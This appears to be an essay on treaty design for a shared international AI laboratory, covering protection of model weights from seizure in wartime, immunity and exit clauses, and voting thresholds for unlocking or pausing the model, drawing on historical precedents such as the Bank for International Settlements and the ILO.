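The main drawback is the added risk of theft. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) favour keeping a model at a few sites so that inspectors can monitor all its uses, and add that protecting weights from the most capable states could take many years. A compromise would be to store encrypted copies widely but run the model in only two or three places. Those places should be in countries unlikely to fight on the same side. Forethought's founders are all American allies or close partners, so spreading data centres among them would protect against a bomb better than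 against a war between alliances.

An organization can also prepare a reserve site and agree its legal status in advance. The best precedent is Canada's promise of full independence to the ILO in Montreal, which the United States never gave the League's economists at Princeton. Canada made that promise during a crisis and could have refused, but a treaty could secure one years earlier. It is hard to predict which country will be safe. The ILO had already rented a refuge in Vichy, which the German army then used as a headquarters. A reserve AI laboratory would also need expensive chips that go out of date while unused. It would be cheaper to keep an encrypted copy of the model there, with enough chips to run it but not to train a new one.

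Written rules of conduct let belligerents know in advance what the organization will refuse to do. The Bank's neutrality declaration probably helped persuade both sides to keep tolerating it, but its rules did not require managers to ask where gold came from. An AI body's rules could bar military use by any belligerent and give all members the same access.

Enforcing a ban on military use would be difficult. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that whether a computation is harmful often depends on what people do with the results. A chip would have difficulty detecting that it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying parcels or bombs. The body would therefore need staff to investigate its users, and someone outside the management to check that these investigations took place. The Bank's directors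 stopped meeting in 1939, and nobody effectively took over their oversight role.

### What the treaty should say about war

An AI treaty should promise immunity in peace and in war, as the Bank's charter did. It should also name the ways a government could harm an AI developer, because "seizure" does not obviously cover copying weights over a network or cutting off a laboratory's electricity. But strong wording did not stop Britain from abandoning full compliance in September 1939. Governments are more likely to respect a wartime clause if it does not require them to help an enemy. The treaty should therefore oblige the developer to stop any work that supports a member's war effort.

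The host state will want a security clause. This clause could be narrower than the Swiss one in the Bank's headquarters agreement, allowing the host to post guards outside and exclude particular people but forbidding it to search the building or copy files. Other measures could lapse after 30 days unless a tribunal extended them. Hosts would probably resist a complete list of permitted measures because they cannot predict every danger, so the ban on searching and copying is the most important term to secure.

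Compulsory arbitration would prevent a government from refusing to answer a complaint. The Bank's tribunal was weak because it depended on governments that were soon at war. A new treaty could avoid this by appointing arbitrators and substitutes in peacetime and letting them issue temporary orders within days. The arbitrators still could not force an army out of a data centre, but their orders would be more useful against a host that wanted to appear law-abiding, or for persuading companies and other governments not to cooperate with a seizure.

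The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would stop the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at every mental task. A state accused of breaking it would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that failed, the complaint would go to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The short deadlines should make states more willing to wait for a ruling before using force. The process could work well for a complaint about a third country, but if the two founding powers accused each other, the original council would have no neutral member.

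### How a member leaves

Exit terms matter because a state that wants to seize a laboratory may prefer to leave the treaty first. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how an agreement capping the computing power used to train AI should end. Its recommendations differ sharply from the 2025 draft on superintelligence.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
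| Duration | Unlimited | Five years |
| Ground for leaving | Extraordinary events that threaten a state's supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | 12 months | Four months |
| Duties before leaving | Remove or permanently disable large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | None specified |
| After leaving | Other states may still act to stop work on superintelligence, by force if necessary | Not covered |
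| If members cannot agree on the next stage | Existing limits continue | Extend for two years or terminate |

Finke chose four months because that is about the fastest any leading data centre has been built. A longer wait could let a country outside the agreement catch up while members were still bound by the limits. If no such country existed, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. This reasoning makes sense for a cap on training, but four months would be dangerously short for a shared laboratory, because a departing member could spend the time copying the weights and recruiting staff.

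Scher and colleagues' draft would make leaving much less attractive, since a departing state would have to give up the equipment it presumably wanted to use. But the draft requires the most cooperation from that state, which would be the least willing to cooperate. If it refused, the other parties could impose sanctions and then take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks and military strikes. The draft also requires its parties not to treat justified strikes as aggression, but a state that had left would have no reason to accept this.

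A government may also stop complying without leaving. Finke describes how Russia suspended its participation in New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States. An AI body's treaty should therefore treat suspension like withdrawal. Either should immediately end the member's access to the model, and the remaining members should replace the key.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has the most relevant exit clause for wartime. A state may withdraw on 12 months' notice, but if it is party to an armed conflict when the notice period ends, it remains bound until the conflict ends. A similar clause in an AI treaty would prevent a belligerent from lawfully withdrawing in order to take the laboratory. Nobody knows how well it would work, because no state with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty and no member has tried to withdraw.

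Neither Finke's agreement nor the 2025 draft sets up a shared developer from the start, so neither needs a rule for who keeps the weights when a member leaves. The simplest rule would be that the organization keeps them. If members terminated the whole treaty, they would need to have agreed in advance whether to share the weights or destroy them, because agreeing during a war would be far harder.

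### Preventing seizure makes obstruction easier

Requiring more members to agree to unlock the model makes seizure harder but obstruction easier. In the five-member example, if three must agree, three can block it by refusing. If four must agree, two can block it, and if all five must agree, one can. The two numbers always add up to one more than the number of members. Under Forethought's plan, six of nine founders could decrypt the weights and four could prevent it.

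In wartime, obstruction is usually the lesser danger for an AI body, because a locked model helps neither army and members can unlock it when the fighting stops. The exception is a body with a monopoly, like MAGIC. If its members had given up their own leading models, a long shutdown could let a country outside the treaty overtake them all. To insure against this, each member might secretly keep a copy, which would defeat the purpose of the lock.

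The power to halt a system is also bargaining power. Aarne and Petrie regard this as an advantage, because countries that were falling behind in AI could use a veto to make the leaders slow down or share technology. But a government could also use an off switch to extract something unrelated to safety, just as the United States used its freeze on the Bank's assets to obtain gold in Switzerland that it could not seize. Even if every member had the same switch, the threat would be most credible from a member with good AI of its own, since it would lose least if the shared model stopped.

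Aarne and Petrie also describe how one state could exploit a veto. They consider chips that accept new rules only when all or most member states have signed them. If all must sign, a state that secretly found a way around the rules could block the repair and remain unrestricted while the rules still bound everyone else. Requiring only a large majority would prevent one state from doing this, although a majority could then impose rules that the minority considered dangerous.

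An AI body can limit the damage by requiring different numbers of votes for different actions. It could require four of its five members to approve moving the weights, but only three to approve ordinary use. Any one member could pause the system for three days, after which it would restart unless two others agreed to keep it off. Permanent destruction would need at least four votes. A member could still obstruct the body by ordering one pause after another, so the treaty would also have to limit how often each member could order a pause.
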